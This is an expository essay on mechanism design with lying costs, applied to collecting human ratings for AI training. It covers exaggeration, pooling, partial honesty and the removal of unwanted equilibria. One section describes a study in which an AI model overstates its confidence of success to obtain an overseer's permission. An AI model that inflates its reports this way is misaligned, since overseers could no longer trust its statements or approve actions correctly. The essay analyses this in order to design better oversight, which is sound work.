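If an annotator's only private information is which of two answers they think is better, the revelation principle holds for any lying costs, with or without payments. This is because the triangle inequality can fail only when there are three different reports, or types, to compare, and here there are only two. The principle may not hold when developers ask how much better an answer is, or when annotators also differ in what they want from the trained model.

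The revelation principle fails more easily without payments. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) point out in *Score-based mechanisms* that truthful mechanisms can then be suboptimal even when the triangle inequality holds. In one of their settings, everyone wants approval, and the designer wants to approve exactly those whose true score is at least zero. Suppose approval is worth 3 and faking costs 1 per point. The designer can get every decision right by setting the pass mark at 3. People with true scores between 0 and 3 fake their way up to it, while those below zero don't because faking would cost them more than approval is worth. Under a truthful rule, the chance of approval can rise by only a third per point, so the designer has to reject some deserving people or approve some undeserving ones.

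Even where the principle holds, finding the best truthful mechanism can take new methods. Economists usually check that nobody wants to tell a very small lie, and then show that larger lies are unattractive too. Severinov and Tam (2019), in *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, show that this approach does not work when every lie has the same cost. A very small lie gains too little to cover that cost, so only large lies limit what the designer can do.

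### Searching without the principle

The revelation principle also saves a lot of computation. When it holds, a designer can check whether a choice function is achievable by considering only honest reporting. Finding payments that make honesty everyone's best choice is then a *linear program*, a kind of problem computers solve quickly. Without the principle, the designer also has to work out which report each type should send. With as many reports as types, there are 27 ways to assign reports for three types and ten billion for ten.

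Kephart and Conitzer show that the problem is *NP-complete*, so there is probably no fast method that solves every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast one. Eleven of the sixteen versions that Kephart and Conitzer examine are NP-complete. The versions differ in whether the designer can use payments, whether each type has to reach a set level of utility, whether lying costs can take any value or only zero and infinity, and whether there are two outcomes or a separate one for each type.

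In the five easy versions, each type gets its own outcome, and the designer can calculate in advance how well off each type must be. The designer then only has to match reports with outcomes, which standard network-flow algorithms do quickly. Having only two outcomes makes the problem harder because many types can share an outcome, and the designer has to decide which of them should share a report.

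Finding a mechanism is hard because a mechanism can encode a logic puzzle. In a proof by Auletta and colleagues that Kephart extends, the puzzle is to decide whether all the clauses in a list, such as "P is true or Q is false", can hold at once. Each clause becomes a type that must get the outcome "true" from one of the few reports it can send. Each variable becomes a type that must get "false" from one of two reports, which stand for the variable and its opposite. A mechanism that gives every type the right outcome also solves the puzzle, so finding mechanisms is at least as hard as solving such puzzles.

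*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* shows that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even in nearly the simplest case, where the only outcomes are "accept" and "reject" and everyone prefers "accept". If everyone ranks the outcomes in the same way, a fast algorithm can find the best truthful mechanism. But when the principle fails, an untruthful mechanism may be better, and the algorithm will not find it. Kephart proves that deciding whether an untruthful mechanism would do better in one fully described problem is as hard as finding the best mechanism.

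These results concern the worst case as the number of types grows. With seven types and seven reports, a computer can check all 823,543 ways of assigning reports to types. But if annotators rate each answer on five criteria with seven levels each, there are 16,807 types and far too many assignments to check. A developer would then need either a cost structure for which the revelation principle holds or some other regularity that makes the search feasible.

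### Has the principle really failed?

Several economists think the failure is a matter of definition. In the produce example, suppose the seller can also tell the buyer, free of charge, what is in the crate. If the seller says "decent", the buyer will take the crate only if the seller first makes it look fresh. A seller with a rotten crate gains nothing by saying "decent", because making it look fresh would cost 30. Every seller describes the crate truthfully, and the outcome is the same as before. Because the buyer has asked for the disguise, it no longer counts as a lie.

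*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) applies this idea to evidence that people either have or lack. If every type has some piece of evidence that proves as much as all its other evidence combined, a simple mechanism that asks for this evidence is enough. If not, a designer can restrict attention to three-stage mechanisms, in which people make free statements, the designer responds, and people then present evidence.

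Deneckere and Severinov (2000), in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs*, study settings in which some messages are costly to send. In a later paper on evidence, they let people present all their evidence at once. Kephart objects that this solution does not carry over well to costly reports, because producing every possible piece of evidence may cost an honest person more than the mechanism offers, in which case that person would not participate. However, according to Perez-Richet and Skreta, Deneckere and Severinov's later work shows that a designer who asks for several costly signals can get close to an efficient outcome even if each lie costs little, presumably because a liar has to bear the cost of every lie.

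Strausz needs only one stage because he redefines an outcome as a decision plus the evidence that the person must present. In Green and Laffont's example, type 2 truthfully reports its type and gets the better outcome only if it presents message 3. Type 1 cannot present that message, so it gains nothing by claiming to be type 2. With this definition, the usual proof of the revelation principle works.

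Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, treat presenting evidence as an action. Myerson's 1982 extension of the revelation principle then applies directly, because it covers people who take actions as well as having private information. It requires people to be honest about their type and willing to take the action that the mechanism recommends.

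It can also matter whether the designer can insist on a particular piece of evidence. Strausz gives an example with two types, each of which has one document of its own and one that both types have. The designer wants to give each type the outcome it likes less, which works if the designer can refuse the shared document. Otherwise, the designer has to respond to that document with one of the two outcomes, and the type that prefers that outcome will present it. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that, for mechanisms that do not randomise, the power to insist makes no difference when every type considers the same outcome the worst. A designer who can impose a large enough fine always has such an outcome, but a developer that can only withhold an annotator's pay may not if the annotator cares more about the model than about the money.

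Perez-Richet and Skreta extend the approach to reports that people can falsify at a moderate cost. Ball and Kattwinkel (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, reach a similar conclusion for statistical tests. In their model, the designer checks people's claims with tests, the probability of passing a test depends on the person's type, and the revelation principle holds. Checking annotators with questions whose answers are known resembles this model more than the produce example, as long as giving a false label costs nothing in itself.

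Kephart accepts that the principle holds "in a particular weak sense" when people can also send a free message, but replies that this does little to help a designer find a good mechanism. The designer still has to decide which costly report to request from each type, which is the NP-hard part of the problem. Perez-Richet and Skreta concede that it is not easy to identify in advance how much falsification to ask of each type. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree over whether the revelation principle is a fact about what mechanisms can achieve or a way of narrowing the search for one. Kephart's reading seems more useful to a developer choosing how to collect labels, because a principle that allows the mechanism to request false reports gives no reason to design for honest ones.

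The reformulation still has practical uses. Perez-Richet and Skreta use it to work out the best mechanism in full for problems with a simple structure, such as approving people based on a single score. They also show that the free message can improve the result. In their example, a college faces applicants with high or low scores, some of whom like football. A place is worth 1 to every applicant, and faking a high score costs 1. The college wants low scorers only if they like football, and it would prefer applicants not to waste effort on faking.

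In the best mechanism, applicants first say, at no cost, which kind they are. Low scorers who like football are certain of a place, but three times out of four the college asks them to submit a faked high score. Other low scorers get a place one time in four and never have to fake a score. Both groups gain a quarter on average, so neither has a reason to pose as the other. This mechanism does better than a rule based only on the submitted scores because its requests are random. If the college always made the same request of applicants of the same kind, it could publish how it treats each score and would not need to ask applicants their kind.

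The equivalent in annotation would be to let people state their judgement freely, then ask some of them for something harder to produce if the judgement is false, such as a written reason that cites particular errors in the worse answer. The developer would still have to work out how much to ask for and from whom. It would also need to know that honest annotators find the task easier, which is less certain now that an AI model can write a plausible reason for either answer.

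## Exaggeration under costs that grow with the lie

When each further step of a lie costs more than the last, lying costs violate the triangle inequality, and the best mechanism may be one in which people lie. The lies tend to be moderate exaggerations, and a simple model predicts their size.

Suppose an annotator rates answers on a numerical scale and gains $b$ for every point they award, perhaps because the team that built the model will decide whether to renew their contract. Their true judgement is $t$ and their report is $r$. A lie costs them $\tfrac{k}{2}(r-t)^2$, where a larger $k$ means that lying troubles them more or carries a greater risk. They choose the report that maximises

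$$br - \frac{k}{2}(r-t)^2.$$

Raising the report a little further brings in $b$ per point and adds $k(r-t)$ per point to the cost of the lie. The annotator stops where the two are equal:

$$r = t + \frac{b}{k}.$$

Everyone with the same $b$ and $k$ therefore exaggerates by the same amount, whatever they think of the answer. If $b = 2$ and $k = 4$, every rating is half a point too high. Nobody is completely honest, because the lying cost of a very small exaggeration is close to zero and less than the benefit.

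A developer who knows $b$ and $k$ can subtract $b/k$ from each rating and recover every judgement exactly. The developer can also cut each annotator's fixed pay by 1, the amount the extra half point earned them. Each annotator still bears a lying cost of 0.5, so they are worse off than if nobody had exaggerated. But an annotator who stops exaggerating while the others continue loses 1 in pay and saves only 0.5 in lying costs.

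### When scruples differ

Suppose one annotator has $k = 1$ and another has $k = 4$, while $b$ is 2 for both. The first inflates by 2 points and the second by 0.5. If the first thinks one answer deserves a 4 and the second thinks another deserves a 5, their ratings are 6 and 5.5, so the worse answer gets the higher rating. The ratings reflect each annotator's aversion to lying as well as their judgement of the answer.

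Subtracting the average inflation of 1.25 leaves the first annotator's ratings 0.75 too high and the second's 0.75 too low, because the second annotator, who is more honest, had inflated their ratings by less than the average. A developer could work out a separate correction for each annotator by having them rate answers whose quality it already knows, but this takes many ratings per person.

Higher stakes make the problem worse. If $b$ doubles to 4, the two annotators inflate by 4 and 1, and the gap between them grows from 1.5 points to 3. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, find that when people can manipulate data, the data become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly. The decision-maker should therefore commit to using the data less than would otherwise seem best.

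An invented example shows why this takes commitment. Half the annotators have $k = 1$ and half have $k = 4$, their scruples are unrelated to their judgements, and the judgements have a variance of 1. Each annotator gains 2 for every point by which the developer's estimate rises. If the developer gives each rating a weight of $w$, an extra point on the rating is worth $2w$ to the annotator. Once the developer has removed the average inflation, its mean squared error is

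$$(1-w)^2 + 0.5625\,w^4.$$

The first term is the error from discounting genuine differences in judgement, and the second is the error from letting differences in annotators' scruples affect the result. Giving ratings full weight produces an error of 0.56. The best weight is 2/3, with an error of 0.22. But once annotators have responded to a promised weight of 2/3, their ratings are reliable enough that the developer would rather use a weight of 0.8. If annotators expect the developer to break the promise, they exaggerate more. The weight then settles at about 0.76, and the error rises to 0.24.

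### Contracts that tolerate exaggeration

When lying costs are quadratic, a designer can always get honest reports by paying the same amount whatever is reported. Any payment that rises smoothly with the report, even if only slightly, makes a small exaggeration worthwhile. An insurer that insisted on honest claims would therefore have to pay the same amount for every loss, which would defeat much of the purpose of insurance.

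Suppose customers' losses have a standard deviation of $1,000, and a customer would pay $500 to be rid of this uncertainty. Exaggerating a loss by $1,000 costs $2,000 in effort and risk, and the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration. The insurer pays a fixed sum plus a share $s$ of the claimed loss. Customers then exaggerate by $250s$ dollars, and the combined cost of the remaining uncertainty and the falsifying is

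$$500(1-s)^2 + 125s^2.$$

The best share is 80 percent. Customers exaggerate by $200, and the insurer allows for this when it sets the premium. The combined cost is $100, compared with $125 if the insurer pays claims in full and $500 if it pays everyone the same.

*Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion for liability insurers that cannot deter fraud by auditing. The best settlement rule pays less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed, and the prospect of litigation limits how much the insurer can underpay.

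Lacker and Weinberg (1989) derived the contract described earlier, which leaves no reason to falsify. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, Lacker and Weinberg also showed that contracts that induce falsification can be better. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) studies incentive contracts for curbing insurance fraud, and Perez-Richet and Skreta report that its best contract also relies on distorted reports.

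*Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) gives a reason besides risk-sharing to tolerate false reports. Falsification can reduce *information rents*, the extra profit that people earn because only they know their type. Suppose a job costs a firm either $100 or $200, with equal probability, and the buyer wants it done in either case. Overstating the cost by $100 takes $20 worth of false paperwork, and overstating it by $200 takes $80.

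Under an honest contract, the buyer pays $200 to a firm that reports a cost of $200. A low-cost firm could make $80 by also reporting $200, so the buyer has to pay it $180 to keep it honest. The average price is $190. If the buyer instead pays the higher price only to firms that report a cost of $300, a high-cost firm needs $220 to cover the job and the false paperwork. A low-cost firm would have to overstate its cost by $200 to get that price, and would make only $220 − $100 − $80 = $40. The buyer can therefore pay the low-cost firm $140, and the average price falls to $180. The $20 that each high-cost firm spends on false paperwork is wasted, but the buyer saves $40 on each low-cost firm.

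### If every lie costs the same

These arguments for tolerating lies depend on larger lies costing more. Severinov and Tam prove that when every lie has the same cost, a seller never gains by letting a substantial share of buyers lie, because the seller can instead ask those buyers for the truth and add the cost of the lie to their price.

In the standard theory, the seller offers buyers with low valuations less than the efficient quantity, or nothing, so that buyers with higher valuations won't pose as them. With a fixed lying cost, posing as a buyer with a very low valuation saves too little money to be worth the lie. In the optimal mechanism that Severinov and Tam derive, buyers with very low valuations get the efficient quantity, as do those with the highest valuations, and only those in between get less.

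A fixed cost of lying also produces a different pattern of lies when the designer pays annotators for each point they report. Suppose they gain 2 per point on a seven-point scale, and any lie costs them 5. Someone whose judgement is 5 would gain only 4 by reporting 7, so they stay honest, but someone whose judgement is 4 would gain 6, so they lie. Everyone with a judgement of 4 or below reports 7, and the top rating now covers both the best answers and the worst. The designer can't recover the true judgements by subtracting a constant from the reports. If the gain is below about 0.83 per point, even the largest lie earns less than 5 and everyone is honest, whereas with quadratic costs any positive gain leads to some exaggeration.

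### A receiver who does not commit

So far the designer has committed to a rule in advance. A developer can do this with pay by writing the rate into the contract. But it seldom makes annotators any promise about how it will use their ratings in training, and it can reinterpret the ratings after they arrive. An annotator who cares about the trained model therefore has to guess what the developer will infer from each rating.

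Kartik models this situation. A sender knows a value $t$ between 0 and 1 and makes a claim. The receiver then forms the best estimate it can, which the sender would like to be higher than the truth by $b$. The sender loses the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the preferred one, and also pays $k$ times the square of the lie. Write $\rho(t)$ for the claim of a sender whose true value is $t$. Wherever different senders make different claims, the claims satisfy

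$$\rho'(t) = \frac{b}{k\,(\rho(t) - t)}.$$

If the inflation $\rho(t) - t$ is $b/k$, the slope is 1 and the inflation stays constant, as in the simple model. But in the equilibria Kartik studies, the lowest sender has no reason to exaggerate if the receiver identifies it anyway. In that case, inflation starts at zero and climbs towards $b/k$ as the true value rises.

Before the true value reaches the maximum, the claims reach the top of the scale. Senders above a certain point all make the highest possible claim, and the receiver cannot tell them apart by their scores. Kartik proves that some of this pooling occurs however costly lying is. On a scale from 0 to 100, with every true value equally likely and senders who want the estimate to be 25 points too high, the formulas give these results:

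| True value | Claim when $k=1$ | Estimate when $k=1$ | Claim when $k=4$ | Estimate when $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| 50 | 74 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| 80 | 100 | 83 | 86 | 80 |
| 95 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 95 |

When $k = 1$, everyone above 66 claims 100, but only those above 90 do when $k = 4$. If lying had no cost, a disagreement of 25 points would be enough to make the claims worthless.

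Senders keep exaggerating and incurring lying costs even though the receiver is not fooled on average. With $k = 1$, if a sender's true value is 50 and they report 50, the receiver will estimate 28, because it expects exaggeration and discounts for it. An honest newcomer among annotators who all exaggerate would be discounted in the same way. Kartik finds that when $k$ is at least ¼, the receiver still does better to interpret inflated claims than to let the sender make the decision, however small their disagreement.

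A cost of this kind can arise even when lying carries no penalty and the sender has no moral objection to it. Kartik notes that if the receiver might take claims literally, a sender who wants only a modest shift in the receiver's action risks causing too large a shift by exaggerating. For example, an annotator who wants a model to be slightly more cautious might not want the developer to take an extreme rating at face value.

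### Penalising departures from a rubric

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows how a developer's attempt to make lying as costly as possible can backfire when the reporting language is imperfect. In the model, the literally correct report is the sender's information plus an error that comes from the language itself. A rating rubric could introduce such an error by giving too much credit for citations. The reporting scale has no upper limit, and the receiver again interprets reports without committing to a rule.

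As before, average inflation is the benefit of an extra point divided by the lying cost, apart from any average error in the language. The benefit now depends on how strongly the receiver's beliefs respond to the report. If senders care only about lying costs and raising the receiver's estimate, a higher lying cost reduces inflation but doesn't make the reports more informative, because senders pass on the full language error at any lying cost.

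Bertomeu and Cheynel then add a cost of deception, which grows with the gap between what the sender believes and what the receiver ends up believing. An annotator who shares the developer's aims might feel such a cost, and so have a reason to depart from the rubric where following it would mislead the developer. A high cost of departing from the rubric discourages these corrections.

For example, suppose the annotator judges quality perfectly, true quality has a variance of 1, the rubric's error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the deception cost has a weight of 4 in their formula. Raising the weight on lying from 1 to 4 cuts average inflation from 0.81 to 0.15 points, but it raises the share of the variation in quality that the developer cannot infer from the report from 5 to 28 percent. Without a deception cost, that share would be 50 percent at either weight on lying.

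A developer can easily subtract the inflation if it is the same for everyone, but not the rubric's error. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that senders can reveal nearly everything at the lowest cost when deception costs are high and some literal untruths are tolerated. A developer would find this combination hard to enforce because it can compare a rating with the rubric but cannot see what the annotator believes. It can probably do more by explaining what the ratings are for and letting annotators flag cases where the rubric works badly.

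### Inflated reports and yes-or-no decisions

Whether inflation matters also depends on how the designer uses the reports. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an AI model that reports how likely an action is to succeed and needs an overseer's permission to take it. The model receives a reward for accuracy under a *proper scoring rule*, which makes the true probability the best report when nothing else is at stake. But the model also benefits from getting permission, so it has a reason to overstate its confidence.

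If the score is quadratic and the chance of permission rises linearly with the report, every report shifts up by the same amount, except near the ends of the scale. As in the simple model, subtracting one published constant corrects the shift. But an overseer who wants to approve exactly those actions above some probability of success cannot use a linear rule.

In the running example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40 percent chance of success. Permission is worth 0.09 to the model, and misreporting costs it the square of the difference between the reported and true chances. A model with a 40 percent chance is just willing to claim 70 percent, because $(0.7 - 0.4)^2 = 0.09$. The overseer therefore approves only actions reported at 70 percent or higher. Models with chances between 40 and 70 percent all report 70, the others report truthfully, and every decision is correct.

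This depends on knowing how much the model values permission. If permission were worth 0.16, a model with a 30 percent chance of success would be just willing to claim 70 percent, and the overseer would approve actions it meant to reject. The reports are also a poor guide for anyone else who uses them, because a report of 70 percent could mean a true chance anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that averaging forecasters' reports does not remove inflation they all share. Inflation is also slow to detect from outcomes, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

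Developers usually train a reward model on the numerical values of annotators' ratings, so the differences between answers' ratings need to be accurate. A developer could tolerate inflated ratings if it only wanted to know whether an answer was good enough to publish.

### Ratings and comparisons

Differences between answers can be accurate even when the ratings are not. If one annotator rates answers A and B, and gains $b$ per point on either, then

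$$r_A - r_B = \left(t_A + \frac{b}{k}\right) - \left(t_B + \frac{b}{k}\right) = t_A - t_B.$$

The inflation cancels when the same annotator rates both A and B, even if the developer knows neither $b$ nor $k$. Suppose A deserves a 3 and B a 4. With $b = 2$, an annotator with $k = 1$ reports 5 and 6, while an annotator with $k = 4$ reports 3.5 and 4.5. Both put B ahead by one point. But if the first annotator rated only A and the second rated only B, A would wrongly come out ahead, 5 to 4.5.

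The cancellation fails near the top of the scale. On a seven-point scale, an annotator who inflates by 2 gives a 7 to both an answer that deserves a 5 and one that deserves a 6. Asking which answer is better avoids this because a comparison has no top rating. If the annotator gains the same whichever answer they choose, they also have no reason to lie. However, a comparison cannot show whether both answers are bad. Asking how much better the chosen answer is restores some of the detail, but gives annotators a scale on which to exaggerate again.

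A motive that depends on content does not cancel. Suppose the annotator gains $b_A$ for each point given to A and $b_B$ for each point given to B, perhaps because A favours a political party they support. The reported difference is then

$$r_A - r_B = t_A - t_B + \frac{b_A - b_B}{k}.$$

If B is really better by one point, and $b_A = 2$ and $b_B = 0$, the annotator with $k = 4$ still rates B half a point higher, but the annotator with $k = 1$ rates A one point higher.

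Asking annotators to choose between two answers does not remove this motive either. Suppose an annotator gains 2 from picking answer A, and picking the worse answer carries a lying cost of $\tfrac{k}{2}g^2$, where $g$ is how much worse they think it is. They will pick A even if it is worse by up to 2 points when $k = 1$, or by up to 1 point when $k = 4$. These lies are hard to spot because they occur in close comparisons, where honest annotators are also most likely to disagree. Adding annotators will not help if most of them have a motive to favor the same answer.

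Developers can make some of these motives harder to act on by hiding which model wrote each answer and showing the two in random order. An annotator who wants a particular company's model to win then cannot easily tell which answer to favour. An annotator who wants to promote a political view can still do so, because the view is visible in the answer itself.

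## How a slight preference for honesty removes unwanted equilibria

A truthful mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, but it may also have equilibria in which people lie. A designer who wants full implementation has to eliminate those. Even a very small lying cost can help, because it deters people who gain nothing by lying.

### Two workers who both claim to be experts

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, describe a manager with two workers, each of whom is privately either a beginner or an expert. There is a delicate task and a perfunctory one, and a high salary and a low one. The manager wants to pay experts more than beginners. If there is one expert, that worker should do the delicate task, and two workers of equal skill should each do half of both. The manager asks the workers what they are and acts on the answers. The assignments are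 worth these amounts, in dollars:

| Assignment | To a beginner | To an expert |
|---|---|---|
| High salary, half of each task | 4 | 4 |
| High salary, delicate task | 2 | 2 |
| Low salary, half of each task | 2 | 1 |
| Low salary, perfunctory task | 4 | 0 |

An expert always does better by being honest, while a beginner does equally well by being honest or lying. If the co-worker says "beginner", a beginner who is honest gets half of each task at low pay, and one who lies gets the delicate task at high pay. Both outcomes are worth 2 to the beginner. If the co-worker says "expert", both answers are worth 4. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for everyone, which makes the rule strategyproof.

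For a beginner, though, claiming to be an expert is also a dominant strategy, and it makes an honest expert or another beginner $2 better off. If every worker claims to be an expert, nobody can gain by changing their answer, and two beginners get $4 each instead of the $2 they would get if both were honest. The manager then pays beginners the high salary and gives them delicate work.

The payoffs come from an abstract example, without workers or salaries, in Repullo's *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (1985). Repullo's original mechanism gave each person a third message, which left only one dominant strategy for each type. The bad equilibrium survived because a lie only has to be a best reply to the other person's lie, not to everything the other person might do. Repullo concluded that a designer should check every equilibrium, since people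 may have no reason to settle on the one in dominant strategies.

### Why a cleverer mechanism does not help

Suppose the manager wants a mechanism that works whatever the workers believe about each other's skill. Each worker's message must then be the best one whatever the co-worker's type, as long as the co-worker plays as intended. Economists call this an *ex post equilibrium*. Brown and colleagues, following Repullo, prove that every mechanism that produces the manager's preferred outcome in such an equilibrium also has another such equilibrium that produces the workers' preferred outcome.

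In any such mechanism, suppose that beginners are meant to send the message $b$ and experts $e$. Now suppose that beginners also send $e$. A beginner whose co-worker sends $e$ is in the same position as one whose co-worker really is an expert. No message is then better than $b$, because the intended messages form an equilibrium. Sending $b$ leads to low pay and the perfunctory task, an outcome worth 4. Sending $e$ leads to high pay and half of each task, which is also worth 4. So no message is better than $e$ either, and everyone sending $e$ is an equilibrium.

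In general, let $f$ be the choice function, $\delta(t)$ the types that people pretend to have, $\sigma$ the intended messages and $h$ the rule that turns messages into outcomes. Then for any message $m_i$,

$$u_i\big(f(\delta(t)),\, t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(t_i, \delta_{-i}(t_{-i})),\, t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(h(m_i, \sigma_{-i}(\delta_{-i}(t_{-i}))),\, t_i\big).$$

The left inequality holds because the pretence is an equilibrium when the manager simply asks for types. The right one holds because the intended messages are an equilibrium of the new mechanism.

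The proof applies only when each person's payoff depends only on their own type. In Whitmeyer's example, described earlier, payoffs depended on both types, and a third message removed the bad equilibrium. The proof also covers only mechanisms that deliver the manager's outcome exactly. A manager who could add one cent to the pay of anyone who says "beginner" would give beginners a strict reason to be honest, without tempting experts, who would lose at least a dollar by lying. A slight dislike of lying has the same effect and costs the manager nothing.

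A designer can also avoid unwanted equilibria without relying on honesty if people never use *weakly dominated* strategies, meaning ones that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Palfrey and Srivastava's *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* shows this for settings like this one. Brown and colleagues' experiment offers evidence on whether people do avoid such strategies.

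### Making a lie pointless

Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person *partially honest* if they tell the truth unless lying would get them an outcome they like better. In the notation used earlier, $c(t, r)$ is positive for every lie but smaller than the difference in value between any two outcomes the person does not consider equally good.

Partial honesty solves the manager's problem immediately because beginners were already indifferent between lying and telling the truth. But most liars do better by lying. In Whitmeyer's example, someone who tells the truth while the other person lies loses 1, and a slight preference for honesty is too small to offset that loss. The designer therefore has to make at least one person indifferent, by ensuring that they can't affect their own payoff by lying.

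Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, do this with only two people, who both know the truth when the designer does not. One of their applications is a legal settlement that should depend on the damage the defendant caused. Without lying costs, no mechanism can achieve this. The plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less whatever the damage was, so they would face the same game in a serious case as in a trivial one.

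Suppose the damage was either $1,000 or $5,000, and the court asks both parties which it was. The defendant's answer alone sets the settlement, but if the plaintiff's answer is different, the defendant also pays the court a fine of $5,000. The plaintiff's answer doesn't affect what they receive, so even a slight preference for honesty makes them tell the truth. If the damage was $5,000, the defendant can admit it and pay $5,000, or deny it and pay $1,000 plus the fine, so the defendant admits it and nobody pays a fine. If the plaintiff had no preference for honesty, there would be a second equilibrium in which the damage was $5,000 but both say $1,000.

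The defendant needs to know only that the plaintiff will not choose an answer that leaves the plaintiff worse off whatever the defendant does. Neither person needs longer chains of reasoning about what the other expects, and small doubts about the other person do not bring back bad outcomes. Kartik and colleagues prove that the method works for any choice function if, for each desired outcome, the designer has an alternative that is worse for one person and just as good for the other. Fining one person or confiscating their goods provides such an alternative. The designer must know how large the fine has to be. If only one of the two has any preference for honesty, the designer must also know which one, because that person has to be the one with nothing at stake.

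### Three or more people

Dutta and Sen's mechanism works without fines if there are at least three people and at least one of them is honest, even if nobody knows which one. Everyone knows the full truth, including what the others want. Each person announces the state of affairs, an outcome and a whole number. If all of them, or all but one, announce the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is desirable in that state, it takes effect. Otherwise, the person who named the highest number gets the outcome they announced.

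Suppose everyone agrees on the same lie. If one person switches to the truth, the others still agree, so the outcome stays the same. A partially honest person therefore switches, and the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium. With one dissenter, any of the others can also break from the agreement, name a high number and get the outcome they like best, and they will refrain only if they already have it. Dutta and Sen assume that an outcome is desirable if everyone, or everyone but one, likes it best, so any equilibrium that remains has a desirable outcome.

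The result holds even when it is uncertain whether anyone is honest, as long as one particular person is partially honest with positive probability, however small. If that person would abandon the shared lie when honest, somebody else can send a message with a high number that takes effect only in that case. The sender then gets their favourite outcome if the person turns out to be honest and changes nothing otherwise, so the shared lie is again not an equilibrium.

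Many economists dislike contests to name the highest number, because a higher number is always available and so nobody has a best choice. Dutta and Sen avoid the contest when everyone is partially honest and the designer can withhold benefits from some people without affecting the others. If all reports agree, each person gets their share of the reported outcome. If exactly one person dissents, that person gets the share they would have received by agreeing, and the others get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. A person's own report never affects what they receive, so every partially honest person strictly prefers the truth to any lie.

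The two-person case is harder because when two reports conflict, the designer can't tell which is false. Dutta and Sen showed that some choice functions can't be implemented even if both people are partially honest, and conjectured that letting the designer withhold benefits would not solve this. Kartik and colleagues disproved the conjecture. Their mechanism doesn't need to identify who lied, because it only ever punishes one of the two people.

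### Many reports and small fines

The fine in the settlement example has to exceed everything the defendant could gain by lying. *Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima, 2008) uses only small fines, in a setting where people hold different private information and all have some dislike of lying. *Implementation and Preference for Honesty* (Matsushima, 2003) had already shown that two people are enough in such a setting if honesty is an equilibrium. When everyone knows the whole truth, the 2003 result covers every choice function but assumes at least three people.

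The 2008 result builds on a method from the early 1990s by Dilip Abreu and Matsushima, in which people report the same information many times and a random draw determines which report counts. If a lie that decided the outcome would be worth $100 to someone, a lie in one of 1,000 reports is worth 10 cents on average, so a 20-cent fine for being the first to lie is enough to deter it. Since everyone wants to avoid lying first, lying disappears from the first report, then the second, and so on to the last. The designer still needs a trustworthy benchmark for spotting the first lie, which a preference for honesty helps provide.

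*Implementation, Honesty, and Common Knowledge* (Matsushima, 2020) gives an explicit version for three or more people who all know the truth. The benchmark is a preliminary report in which people state probabilities. It has no effect on the decision, but each person pays a small penalty that grows with the squared distance between their report and other people's. Selfish people therefore want to match the others, while honest people want to report something slightly closer to the truth.

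For example, suppose everyone plans to report a probability of 60 percent for something they know to be false, and an honest person would lower this to 50. A selfish person who thinks each of the others has a one in ten chance of being honest expects an average of 59, so their best report is 59. An honest person then goes lower still, the average falls again, and the process stops only when everyone reports zero.

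Matsushima proves that unwanted equilibria can be removed even if all the participants are selfish and know that they all are, as long as this is not *common knowledge*. For instance, someone may still suspect that another person is unsure whether the rest are selfish. This condition is very weak mathematically, but the result is probably a poor guide to how paid annotators behave, because it relies on people reasoning through many rounds about each other's beliefs.

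### When something else breaks the tie

A preference for honesty can decide a tie only if no other motive is stronger. Matsushima (2020) points out that the earlier results assume that honest people never tell a *white lie*, here meaning a lie that leaves their own material payoff unchanged, and calls this assumption very restrictive. In the settlement example, a plaintiff with a grudge might lie to get the defendant fined, and a sympathetic one might go along with the defendant's lie. Matsushima's 2020 mechanism only requires honest people to feel guilty about lies that profit them, and its penalty for not matching gives everyone a small financial interest that can outweigh grudges and sympathies.

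Kartik and colleagues note that people may not care about being truthful when they have to report other people's preferences as well as their own. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) examine how well Dutta and Sen's main result holds up when people care about truthfully reporting the preferences of only some members of the group.

The assumption that everyone knows the truth is harder to justify for annotation, because annotators know their own opinion of an answer but can only guess at their colleagues' opinions. Kartik and colleagues report that their approach extends to people who know different things only if the others could together supply whatever information any one person has. Sincere personal judgements do not meet this condition. The assumption is more reasonable for facts that several competent annotators can all see, such as whether a summary gets a date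 wrong.

Honest mistakes also do more damage than the theory accounts for. Suppose a developer uses Dutta and Sen's rule, without the number contest, to pay three annotators who each independently identify the better of two answers 90 percent of the time. However carefully an annotator works, they earn nothing when the other two disagree with each other, which happens 18 percent of the time.

Under the same rule, no annotator's pay depends on their own label, so annotators have no financial reason to lie or to read the answers. In the invented example earlier, reading both answers cost an annotator $1.00 and lying aversion was worth 30 cents, so an annotator paid this way would click at random. The plaintiff in the settlement example already knows the damage, while an annotator would have to put in unrewarded effort to learn which answer is better. These mechanisms therefore suit people who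 have already formed a judgement, and the developer needs some other reward to get annotators to form one.

### Typing "I am a beginner"

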